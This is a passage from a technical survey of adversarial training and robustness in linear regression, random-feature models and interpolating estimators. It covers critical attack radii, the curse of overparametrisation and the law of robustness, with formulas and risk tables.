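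Without label noise, the trade-off disappears for small attacks. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* proves that the true coefficients β then minimise both the standard and the adversarial risk as long as ε is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Moving the fit a small distance t away from β reduces its norm by at most t, which lowers the attack term by at most about 2ε²‖β‖t. But the move also creates prediction errors of typical size t, which raise the term that multiplies error by norm in the adversarial risk by 2√(2/π)ε‖β‖t. This increase is larger than the reduction until ε reaches 0.80. Once ε exceeds √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, always predicting zero minimises the noise-free adversarial risk. With label noise, the prediction error is never zero, so a small move barely changes it, and some shrinkage lowers the adversarial risk for every ε > 0.

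Correlated features can make the trade-off start much earlier. If half of ‖β‖² lies along a direction with variance 1 and half along a direction with variance 0.01, the lower limit drops from 0.80 to 0.11, while the upper limit hardly changes. Between the limits, ridge regression with unlimited data gives the best coefficients, shrinking the weak direction most. These coefficients depend on the covariance of the inputs as well as on β, so noise-free labels are not enough to determine them. Unlabelled inputs help because they provide information about the covariance.

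### Scarce and plentiful data

With limited data, the training problem involves a random table X of np numbers. Javanmard and colleagues rewrite it as a minimisation over z and a maximisation over u, in which X appears only in the product uᵀXz. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem then lets them replace the table with two random vectors, one of n entries and one of p. An older inequality by Gordon compares the two problems in one direction, and convexity supplies the other. If the length of the simpler problem's solution converges, the length of the original's solution converges to the same limit. The simpler problem depends on its random vectors only through averages, which become constants as n and p grow in proportion. This leaves an optimisation over five numbers.

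The table gives the limiting risks for ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, with ε = 0.5 in both training and testing. Ordinary training means least squares when p ≤ n and the minimum-norm fit when p > n.

| p/n | Standard risk, ordinary | Standard risk, adversarial training | Adversarial risk, ordinary | Adversarial risk, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
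| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.3 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.9 | infinite | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.4 | 4.42 | 4.2 |

With ten examples per feature, least squares is already close to the true coefficients, so the penalty mostly adds bias and the standard risk rises. With two examples per feature, the fit is noisy, and the standard risk falls because the penalty reduces variance more than it increases bias. Javanmard and colleagues note that earlier experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern.

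Adversarial training reduces the risk under attack in every row, but from p = n/2 onwards the risk is still higher than 2, the risk of always predicting zero. The penalty in adversarial training is too weak because it depends on the training errors, which are much smaller than the errors on new inputs when there are many features. At p = 2n, the fit reproduces about 87% of the training labels exactly.

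For p < n, a sufficiently small radius always lowers the standard risk if there is label noise. With γ = p/n and N the squared norm of the least-squares fit, Javanmard and colleagues' expansion for small ε is

$$R\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma}-2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\frac{\sigma^3\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt N}\;\varepsilon .$$

In the example, the risk initially falls at a rate of 3.2 per unit of ε for n = 2p, but at only 0.2 for n = 10p. For n = 10p, the risk starts to rise again at about ε = 0.15.

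Double descent still occurs under adversarial training, but the peak moves to larger p as ε grows. At ε = 0.1, the standard risk rises from 6.1 at p = n to about 7.7 near p = 1.1n, then falls to 6.0 at p = 1.2n. At ε = 0.5, the peak is near p = 1.75n, where the risk is only about 2.5. Javanmard and colleagues found the same shift in simulations. The lowest risk in this model is at small p, as it is without attacks.

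### The critical radius

The peak moves because an attacked training set is harder to fit exactly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* shows that, for p > n and linearly independent training inputs, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm exact fit for every attack radius up to a critical value and for none above it.

For ℓ2 attacks, the proof can start from the minimum-norm fit β̂ = Xᵀa, where a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Moving the coefficients by a small vector v turns the training errors from zero into |xᵢᵀv|. To first order, the training objective changes by

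$$2\varepsilon\left(\frac{\|\hat\beta\|}{n}\sum_i|x_i^\top v|+\varepsilon\sum_i a_i\,x_i^\top v\right).$$

The first term is the cost of no longer fitting the labels, and the second is the possible gain from a shorter coefficient vector. The gain cannot exceed ε·maxᵢ|aᵢ| times the sum of the |xᵢᵀv|. No move helps, therefore, if

$$\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon=\frac{\|\hat\beta\|}{n\max_i|a_i|}.$$

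Since the objective is convex, β̂ is then a global minimum. For a larger ε, changing only the prediction for the example with the largest |aᵢ| lowers the objective. The same argument applies to attacks bounded in other norms, with the dual norm measuring the size of β, so training on weak ℓ∞ attacks returns the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

With one training example, the critical radius is the length of its input, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 for this report's first example, with features (1, 2) and label 5. Adversarial training leaves the coefficients at (1, 2) when ε is below this radius. When ε is larger, the best coefficients are zero because the attacker can cancel the whole input. With more examples, the coefficients usually shrink gradually between these two extremes as ε grows, and are exactly zero once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁ for ℓ2 attacks.

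Each aᵢ equals the error in predicting example i from a fit to the other examples, divided by the squared length of the part of xᵢ perpendicular to the other inputs. Near p = n that perpendicular part can be tiny, so the critical radius ε̄ is close to zero. The radius grows as features are added. In the case with forty examples and a hundred features, it is typically around 0.17 at p = 60, 0.33 at p = 80 and 0.5 at p = 100.

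That full model beats predicting zero for attack radii up to about 0.37. Throughout this range, training on attacks of the same radius leaves the fit unchanged and so gives no extra protection. A larger training radius might give some. In the experiments of *Regularization properties*, too, the best training radius was not always the one used at test time.

For normal data with p/n fixed, the largest of n prediction errors grows slowly with n, so the critical radius ε̄ tends to zero. This is why the limiting theory of Javanmard and colleagues has no range of ε over which the solution stays the same. But the convergence is very slow. With ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, 500 examples and 1,000 features, ε̄ is still about 0.24.

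### What the equivalence says about robustness

It is tempting to conclude that minimum-norm fits past the threshold are robust, since each one solves an adversarial training problem whose radius grows with p. *Regularization properties* supports this with a bound on new inputs:

$$\sqrt{R^{\mathrm{adv}}}-\sqrt R\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\bar\varepsilon}\times\sqrt{\text{training error under attacks of radius }\bar\varepsilon}.$$

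But when the model fits the training data exactly, all of its training error under attack comes from the attack, so the last factor is ε̄‖β̂‖_*. The critical radius cancels, leaving ε‖β̂‖_*, the same bound that the identity for a single input gave. A large critical radius is therefore no additional evidence of robustness. Robustness still depends on whether the norm falls as features are added.

The norm that the fit minimizes also has to match the attack. The paper found that the critical radius grew relative to the size of the inputs in five settings, including predicting a wheat trait from genes, and that robustness improved with p. For a minimum-ℓ2-norm fit under ℓ∞ attacks, the paper's bound instead grows with √p, as in the weak-feature example. Training on ℓ∞ attacks would select a different exact fit.

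### Comparison with ridge, lasso and square-root lasso

As the radius shrinks, adversarial training reaches the minimum-norm fit at a positive radius and keeps it at every smaller positive radius, whereas ridge regression reaches it only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. When the radius is large enough, ℓ2 adversarial training sets the coefficients to exactly zero, which ridge regression does not do at any finite penalty.

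In between, the methods can be hard to tell apart. The lasso adds λ‖β‖₁ to the mean squared error, which sets many coefficients to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, *Regularization properties* found that the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training produced almost the same coefficients as their penalties varied. A special case shows why. If every label is positive, the features have mean zero and the coefficients are small enough, then all the residuals are positive and their mean is just the mean label ȳ. Adversarial training then minimises

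$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\bar y\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

For ℓ∞ attacks, this has the same solution as the lasso with some λ.

The penalty is easier to choose in adversarial training than in the lasso. The standard guarantee for the lasso requires λ to be proportional to σ√(log p / n), so the analyst must know the noise level σ. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, a radius proportional to √(log p / n) gives a similar guarantee. This radius doesn't depend on σ because noisier labels produce larger training errors, which strengthen the penalty. Square-root lasso, which replaces the mean squared error with its square root, has the same property. For large samples, though, this radius is above the critical radius. The guarantee concerns accuracy on the training inputs, and an exact fit would reproduce all the noise in their labels.

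Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place adversarial training and square-root lasso at the two ends of one family. The attacker chooses a radius tᵢ for each training example, subject to

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^{\,k}\Big)^{1/k}\le\varepsilon,\qquad 2\le k\le\infty .$$

As k tends to infinity, the attack limit becomes the same for every example, as in ordinary adversarial training. At k = 2, the attacker's best choice is to make tᵢ proportional to the existing error |rᵢ|, and for ℓ∞ attacks the worst-case loss is the square of the square-root lasso objective. Stefansson and colleagues prove that every member of the family, not just ordinary adversarial training, returns a minimum-norm exact fit for small ε and zero for large ε. For every member, the radius can be set without knowing the noise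 level.

### When more training data hurt

Adding data at a fixed training radius can raise the standard risk. For example, with independent normal features, ‖β‖² = σ² = 1 and ε = 1, adversarial training gives a standard risk of about 1.7 when n = 2p. With more than about 7.3 examples per feature, ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁ falls below 1, so the fit is zero and the standard risk is 2. This happens because zero is the best fit under attacks of this size, and more data bring the estimate closer to it, even though other coefficients predict better on unaltered inputs.

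*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) studies this effect in classification. The inputs are normal with mean m in one class and −m in the other, with standard deviation s in each feature. The classifier's weights lie between −W and W, the loss is minus the label times the score, and the attacks are ℓ∞ with size at most ε. The paper states a theorem with three regimes for the loss on unaltered inputs. If the attacker is weak, more data always lower the loss. If ε is slightly below m, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the number of training examples n grows. If ε is at least m, more data always raise the loss beyond some n.

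The middle regime does not seem to follow from the training problem as they define it. Let z be the average of label times feature over the training set. The best weight is W if z > ε, −W if z < −ε, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is W times

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(m-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(m+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If ε < m, the first term rises with n and the second falls, so every additional example lowers the loss. The three regimes do appear if a weight takes the sign opposite to z, instead of zero, whenever |z| < ε. The harm from strong attacks holds either way: if ε > m, more data drive the weight to zero or to the wrong sign.

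A simulation by Min and colleagues provides separate evidence for a middle regime under a different loss. They simulated a one-feature classifier that minimises the number of errors, with m = s = 1, and the error rose and then fell for radii between 0.7 and 1.0.

They also tried linear regression with one feature and found only two regimes. More data began to hurt at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard normal inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. They suggest that the Poisson inputs are more robust because their values are at least one unit apart. A simpler explanation is that the Poisson inputs are larger. Their root-mean-square size is 6.4, and dividing their range of radii by 6.4 gives 0.6 to 1.1, close to the range for normal inputs.

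### Training by stochastic gradient descent

The results above describe the exact minimum of the training objective. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (July 2026) worked out the path that training takes. The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent that attacks each example and uses it for a single update of the coefficients. With many features and a number of steps proportional to p, the risks follow deterministic curves given by a system of differential equations.

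For least squares with centred normal inputs, the average step is that of ridge regression with a changing penalty and learning rate. The penalty is the expression for g above with w = 0, evaluated at the current coefficients instead of the final ones. The learning rate is multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)·ε/a. If ε = 0.5 and √R goes from ten times the coefficient norm early in training to a tenth of it later, the penalty falls from about 4.1 to 0.06, and the learning rate rises from 1.04 to 5 times its nominal value. Training therefore mostly keeps the coefficients small at first and mostly fits the data later.

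The changing penalty makes it harder to choose a step size. In ordinary least squares without label noise, the errors vanish at the true coefficients, so a small enough constant learning rate always brings the fit closer to them. Under attack, the errors are never all zero, and each new example pushes the coefficients away from the best solution even after they reach it. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards that solution. Choosing each step to lower the adversarial risk as much as possible can make the steps far too small if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

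If the ratio of norm to error settles, as it did in the simulations, the final coefficients are on average those of ridge regression with the final penalty. As the learning rate goes to zero, this recovers the limits of 0.80 and 1.25 for independent features without label noise. At any positive learning rate, neither the standard risk nor the norm reaches zero, even where the best coefficients are exactly β or zero. Training that stops at a positive learning rate therefore gives a different trade-off from the one at the optimum.

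These dynamics are not relevant to the second descent, because training uses each example only once. It therefore does not minimise the error on a fixed training set, and there is no interpolation threshold at which the risk could peak.

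## Random-feature models trained on attacked inputs

In linear regression, every added feature is also a new input coordinate that an attacker can change. In a random-feature model, the number of features, or width, can grow while the input stays the same. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022; final version in the *Annals of Statistics*, 2024), Hassani and Javanmard calculated the adversarial risk of such a model when its second layer is fitted by adversarial training. They concluded that a very wide model can be less robust than a narrower one.

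### The model

Each input x has D independent standard normal coordinates, and its label is xᵀβ + e, with ‖β‖ = 1 and noise of variance σ². The model predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j\,\varphi(w_j^\top x),\qquad \varphi(z)=\max(0,z)-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The first-layer vectors w_j have length one and random directions, and they never change. Subtracting the constant gives every feature a mean of zero. Training chooses θ to solve

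$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\Delta_i)\big)^2 ,$$

so the attacker changes the raw input, and the change reaches the features only through the first layer. The numbers n, p and D grow in fixed proportion while ε stays the same. A typical input has length √D, so with 100 coordinates an attack of radius 1 moves it by a tenth of its length.

### From the attack to a few scalar equations

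The attack has no exact formula here because φ has a kink at zero. But a random direction w_j is almost perpendicular to any given change Δ, so the attack moves most of the values w_jᵀx only slightly, and few are close enough to zero to change sign. The model is therefore nearly linear over the inputs the attacker can reach, and the worst error is |y − f(x)| plus ε times the length of the gradient of f at x. Hassani and Javanmard bound the error of this approximation by a multiple of log D/D^{1/6}. That bound is of no use at D = 100, though their simulations at that size agree closely with the theory.

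The gradient is the sum of θ_jw_j over the features that are switched on at x. Its length is almost the same for nearly all training examples, so one number, which they write as ‖Jθ‖, can stand in for all of them. For large D their matrix J gives

$$\|J\theta\|^2\approx\|v\|^2+t,\qquad v=\tfrac12W^\top\theta,\quad t=\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2,$$

where W has the w_j as rows. The vector v is the average gradient. The term t arises because different inputs switch on different features.

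The features themselves are still nonlinear. As in ordinary random-feature regression, a linear part plus independent noise can replace them, here ½Wx plus normal noise of variance 0.09 in each feature. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) had proposed extending this replacement to adversarial training, and Hassani and Javanmard proved that it works. The standard risk is then

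$$R=\sigma^2+\|v-\beta\|^2+\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)t,$$

and the adversarial risk follows from R and ‖Jθ‖ through the same Gaussian formula as in linear regression.

Finally, the convex Gaussian minimax theorem reduces training to a problem with five scalar unknowns. With q = ε‖Jθ‖/√R, the result is

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}\to R\Big(1+q^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,q\Big),\qquad R=R_p+\alpha^2 .$$

Here R_p is the lowest standard risk that p random features allow even with unlimited data, and α² is the additional risk from training. R_p has a closed form, which gives σ² + 0.45 at p = D and σ² + 0.07 at p = 6D. The number α is one of the five unknowns, and q equals ν/k, where k is a ratio of two others and ν solves

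$$\frac{\gamma(1+k)}{\varepsilon\sqrt R}=\frac{\nu}{k}+\nu\,\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{\nu}{\sqrt2}\Big)+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,e^{-\nu^2/2},$$

with γ another of the unknowns and erf the error function. The trained model exactly fits those examples that a fit to the others would predict with an error below ν√R.

### Robust error against width

Hassani and Javanmard checked the theory by running gradient descent on the training objective with D = 100, n = 300 and σ² = 0.5. They also plotted the theoretical adversarial risk for n = 3D at several noise levels. At p = 0 the model always predicts zero, so its risk is 1 + σ² under any attack.

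For weak attacks, the risk is lowest at a finite width past the interpolation threshold and rises again beyond that width. This holds for ε up to 0.5 without label noise, and for ε up to 0.05 with σ² = 0.5. For ε of 1 or more, the risk rises from the start, peaks past p = n and then falls, but it stays above 1 + σ², the risk of always predicting zero. The peak is at p = n without an attack and moves to larger p as ε grows, as in linear regression.

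In this solvable model, increasing the attack radius changes the best width from more than n features to zero. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) leaves open whether a larger radius also makes extra width more harmful in networks with a trained first layer.

More data can move the best width below the threshold. At ε = 0.1 and one of the plotted noise levels, this happens once n is at least 10D. At another noise level, with n = 100D or 1,000D, the risk rises with p/n over the whole plotted range. These curves must also start at 1 + σ² and fall before they rise, but the fall ends once p reaches a modest multiple of D, which is a tiny fraction of n. The true rule is linear in D coordinates, so a model with dozens of features per coordinate gains little from adding more.

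### Why extra width hurts

Hassani and Javanmard suggest that a robust model may have to give up some accuracy on the training points to do well near them. Their formulas also suggest a more specific cause: a very wide model can memorise its training labels with a very small gradient.

Suppose p is much larger than n, and take any linear part v. The nonlinear parts of the features can absorb the leftovers yᵢ − xᵢᵀv, and this adds only about Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀv)²/(0.36p) to t. The exact fit with the smallest ‖Jθ‖ therefore approximately minimises

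$$\|v\|^2+\frac{1}{0.36\,p}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-x_i^\top v\big)^2 .$$

This is ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of λ = 0.36p/n. Ordinary training makes ‖θ‖ small instead. A linear part adds only (D/p)‖v‖² to ‖θ‖², because it is spread over many features, and the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.36D/n at every width. So widening an ordinary model doesn't change its built-in penalty, while widening an adversarially trained one keeps raising it, and the model ends up memorising the signal along with the noise.

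The contrast fits the account of benign overfitting, which requires a few strong directions for the signal and many weak ones for the noise. Ordinary training of a wide random-feature model has both. When size is measured by gradient length, the D signal directions have a variance of about 1 and the rest about 0.36, which removes most of the difference in strength between them.

At this exact fit, ‖Jθ‖² is about (1 + σ²)n/(0.36p), which tends to zero as p/n grows. The training objective is ε² times that. Training minimizes the objective, so the trained model's value is no larger, and its gradient must also tend to zero. For every ε > 0, the predictions on new inputs therefore tend to zero and the risk returns to 1 + σ², which means the risk curve turns up again at some width. Hassani and Javanmard describe their curve for ε close to zero as ordinary double descent, with the lowest error at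 infinite width, but by this argument that is true only at ε = 0.

The table gives approximate limits from these formulas for n = 3D, σ² = 0.5 and an attack of radius 0.1. Ordinary training means the exact fit with the smallest ‖θ‖. At these widths, adversarial training with ε = 0.1 also fits nearly every label.

| p/n | Standard risk, ordinary | Standard risk, adversarial training | Adversarial risk, ordinary | Adversarial risk, adversarial training |
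|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.44 |
| ∞ | 0.69 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.50 |

With ordinary training, the second descent still occurs under this attack. Adversarial training reverses it, and from p = 5n onwards it makes the model clearly less robust to the attack used in training.

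### Training radius and amount of data

At p = 10n, the ordinary fit has lower adversarial risk than the adversarially trained fit for attacks up to about ε = 0.6. Predicting zero beats the ordinary fit above about ε = 0.4, so where adversarial training beats the ordinary fit, predicting zero beats both. Training with a smaller positive radius would not help, because it gives the same exact fit. A ridge penalty on θ should help, because it again penalises memorisation heavily relative to fitting the signal. Stopping gradient descent early may do the same. Clarysse and colleagues found a related effect in classification, where adversarial training reduced robustness when data were scarce.

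The result also depends on where the training attack acts. The latent-space classifier of Vilucchio and colleagues is equivalent to a random-feature model for large n, p and D, but its training attacks change the features directly. Training against them therefore penalises ‖θ‖, and fitting the signal adds little to that penalty. In that model, extra features can improve overall robustness, though they make some inputs more vulnerable.

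For extra width to do harm, the training set must also be limited. With unlimited data, adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk itself, and an extra feature cannot raise that minimum because the model can give that feature zero weight. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) computed the best trade-offs between standard and adversarial risk that random features allow when the data distribution is known. The attacker could shift the whole input distribution by a limited average distance. Both risks fell as the width grew, although a trade-off between them remained.

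### The size of the attack

Hassani and Javanmard keep ε fixed while inputs get longer. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) instead let the attacker move an input by a fixed fraction of its length. They call a model robust if its sensitivity, the length of the input times the length of the gradient, stays bounded as the problem grows. For ordinary training on noisy labels, they prove that the sensitivity of random features grows at least like n^{1/6}, however wide the model. The proof requires p to be much larger than n and D, n to be smaller than about D^{3/2}, and an activation whose average slope is not zero.

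This problem is different from the curse of overparametrisation. In their experiments with 1,000 input coordinates and tanh features, sensitivity levelled off as width increased rather than getting worse. The standard is also very strict for the linear rule in Hassani and Javanmard's data. Even the true coefficients have a sensitivity of about √D, so no width could be expected to help under attacks of that size.

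*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) bounds the typical gradient of random-feature models whose width is comparable to D. If such a model fits noisy labels with training error well below the noise level, its gradient on inputs of length one is at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. For inputs of length √D, the bound becomes √(n/D), which stays constant in the proportional limit. The bound applies to fits whose weights are linear combinations of the training examples' feature vectors, such as ridge and minimum-norm fits. Adversarial training can produce fits outside this class, which is how it memorises noise with an ever smaller gradient. In Dohmatob's experiments, the gradient of the minimum-norm fit also showed several descents, so it can be non-monotone, as prediction error can.

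### Random and trained first layers

The calculation above depends on features that can fit the labels while keeping the gradient small, and a trained first layer could have those too. A random first layer, however, cannot learn better features. No comparable exact curve exists for adversarial training of both layers, so the evidence about trained first layers is indirect.

Bombari and colleagues also studied the tangent-kernel model of a network with a trained first layer. With an even activation such as z², the model's sensitivity after ordinary training is at most about √(nD/P), apart from a logarithmic factor, where P is the total number of parameters, so a wide enough model is robust. But such a model gives x and −x the same prediction, so it cannot learn a linear rule at all. The theorem assumes nothing about the labels except their overall size, and it does not guarantee accuracy on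 new inputs. For the data in Hassani and Javanmard's model, such robustness would again mean predicting values close to zero.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that ordinary gradient training can lead ReLU networks of any width to non-robust solutions, so fixed first layers are not the only source of vulnerability. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) shows that, if the attack radius is small enough, the adversarial training objective for wide deep networks has infinitely many exact minima with good adversarial risk, but it does not show that any training method finds them. If the curse carries over to trained networks, it is therefore more likely to come from which minimum training selects than from a lack of good ones.

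### Splitting the adversarial risk

No published work appears to split the adversarial risk of a random-feature model into parts due to initialisation, sampling and label noise, as Adlam and Pennington did for the standard risk. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) comes closest. It divides the adversarial risk of trained networks into bias and variance, but does not separate the three sources of randomness. It attacks each test input separately for every training set and averages the resulting predictions. The adversarial bias is the squared error of that average, and the adversarial variance is the spread around it. The variance was small compared with the bias at all the attack radii tested.

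The standard risk and the mean squared gradient would be straightforward to split among the three sources, because both are averages of squares and the analysis of variance applies to each. The remaining term of the adversarial risk, 2√(2/π)·ε√R‖Jθ‖, is proportional to the product of their square roots and has no natural division among the sources.

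## Limits that hold for every interpolating function

The fits in the earlier sections come from particular methods, such as choosing the shortest coefficient vector or training on attacked inputs. A different method might find an exact fit that is harder to attack. Two results limit what any method can achieve when labels are noisy. The first limits how smooth a fit with a given number of parameters can be, and the second limits how low the adversarial risk can be for any function that fits the labels closely, however many parameters it has.

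### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\qquad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is its steepest slope anywhere. For a linear model, L equals ‖β̂‖. For any model, an ℓ2 attack of size ε can change the prediction by at most Lε, so a small L guarantees robustness, but a large L does not rule it out.

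In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on L, which they called the universal law of robustness. Here p counts all adjustable parameters of a model, not just regression coefficients, and D is the number of input coordinates. Labels lie between −1 and 1 and have noise variance σ² > 0. The parameters may grow at most polynomially with n and D, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. The inputs must be isoperimetric, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its mean:

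$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-Dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some constant c. Independent normal coordinates with variance 1/D satisfy this with c = 1, and so, up to the constant, do uniform inputs on the unit sphere. In both cases a typical input has length about one.

Suppose that a model's mean squared training error is below σ² by at least η, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability over the training data, every such function in the class satisfies

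$$L\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nD}{p}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but keeping L bounded takes about nD.

The proof first considers a single function f, chosen before the data are drawn. For its training error to fall below the noise level, its values must correlate with the noise, meaning that the average of eᵢ(f(xᵢ) − 𝔼f), where eᵢ is the noise in label i, must be at least a constant times η. By isoperimetry, each term is only about L/√D in size, and the terms have random signs, so their average is typically about L/√(nD). Ignoring constants, the probability that this average reaches η is at most exp(−nDη²/L²).

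A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a fine grid over the parameters comes close to all of them. The grid has about exp(p) points, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. A function on the grid can fit the noise only if exp(p) × exp(−nDη²/L²) is not tiny, which requires L² to be at least about η²nD/p.

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates each, so nD is about 154 million. Without constants and logarithms, √(nD/p) is 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 12 for one with a million and 1 for one with 154 million. The first factor, η, also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If that share of ±1 labels is flipped at random, σ² is 0.13, and the figure for a million parameters drops from 12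 to 1.6.

These figures show how L scales, but the theorem does not guarantee them. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants. For an exact fit to random ±1 labels with normal inputs, the lower bound on L is √(nD/Q)/512, where Q is at least 3.9p. With 50,000 parameters, this bound is at most 0.055. A single pair of inputs with opposite labels gives a stronger bound, since the labels differ by 2 and the inputs are typically 1.4 apart, so L must be at least about 1.4.

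Adding parameters cannot lower the bound for linear regression, because each new coefficient comes with a new input coordinate. Since p = D, the bound is of order √n in every dimension. If the features are divided by √p, the norm of the minimum-norm fit levels off near √(n(‖β‖² + σ²)) as p increases, so it also grows as √n.

### Many parameters are necessary but not sufficient

The law rules out smooth fits with too few parameters. It does not imply that a model with nD parameters is smooth, or that training would find a smooth fit if one existed.

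Random features are a counterexample, because the law's bound shrinks to zero as their width grows but the sensitivity bound of Bombari and colleagues does not. In their experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, features with a squared activation were much less sensitive than tanh features with the same number of parameters.

Smooth fits exist at about the size the law of robustness requires. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, constructs a two-layer ReLU network with 2n hidden units, and so about 2nD parameters, that fits all n labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The construction needs high-dimensional, well-separated inputs.

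Shmalo's main theorem removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation. With m hidden units, the bound is a constant times η√(n/m), up to a logarithm, which matches the earlier bound because p is about mD. A grid over unlimited weights would be infinite, so the proof counts functions instead. Each ReLU unit bends the function along one hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the slope is at most L everywhere, no bend can change it by more than 2L, so any function computed with enormous weights can also be computed with moderate ones. The theorem does not extend to deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

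The assumption about the inputs matters more for overparameterised models. Peter replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows heavier tails, and the bound stays the same as long as Q is at most 61n, or p at most about 16n. For larger models, the lower bound on L falls like 1/p instead of 1/√p, so it excludes smooth fits only up to about n√D parameters instead of nD. Peter also shows that very large classes do reach this lower L for some inputs that meet the weaker condition, those with independent Laplace-distributed coordinates.

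Wu and colleagues drop the condition and allow any distribution on a bounded region. The bound loses the factor √D and becomes η√(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough. They see this as consistent with networks of about a million parameters that fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Another possible explanation for those networks is the small amount of label noise in the example above.

They also prove a bound in which p does not appear:

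$$L\ge\text{constant}\times\eta\,n^{1/D}.$$

If n points lie in a bounded region of D-dimensional space, many of them have a neighbour within a distance of about n^{−1/D}. As n grows, this distance shrinks but the difference between the neighbours' noisy labels does not, so a function that fits the labels exactly must become steeper. For realistic sample sizes, the distance is small only in low dimensions, where an exact fit to noisy labels cannot be smooth, however many parameters the model has.

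The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying the score by ten multiplies L by ten without changing any answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use "class stability", the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different answer. They show that, under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, a classifier that fits label noise has stability of at most about √(p/(nD)). Stability that does not shrink with D therefore needs about nD parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with network width.

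The signed distance to the decision boundary has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so under isoperimetry it rarely differs from its mean by more than about 1/√D. With D = 3,072 and c = 1, the average distance can be 0.1 only if the classifier assigns the same class to all but one input in a million. A highly stable classifier that fits the training data exactly is therefore nearly constant, with small exceptions around some training points, much like the regression models that became robust by predicting values close to zero.

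### Any estimator that fits noisy labels

The law of robustness bounds a slope, but a steep slope need not raise the adversarial risk. Peng and Yang (2026) bound the risk itself in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They study nonparametric regression, which assumes that the true function is smooth but not that it has a particular formula. As in Hou and colleagues' work on wide networks, inputs fill the unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, and the risk uses the true value at the original input. The true function again has smoothness α (here, roughly α bounded derivatives), and the label noise is normal.

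Peng and Yang consider every estimator that comes within a tolerance δ of each training label. Exact interpolation is the case δ = 0. The lowest worst-case adversarial risk that such an estimator can guarantee is, up to constants,

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\alpha)}+n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+D)}+\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|e_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx .$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The first two terms are the best rate without any requirement to fit the labels, the same as in Hou and colleagues' result. The integral is the additional error caused by that requirement.

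The lower bound uses the attack described earlier for wide networks, which moves the input to the reachable training example with the largest noise. If the true function is zero, every label is pure noise, so the fitted value at that example must have absolute value at least |eᵢ| − δ.

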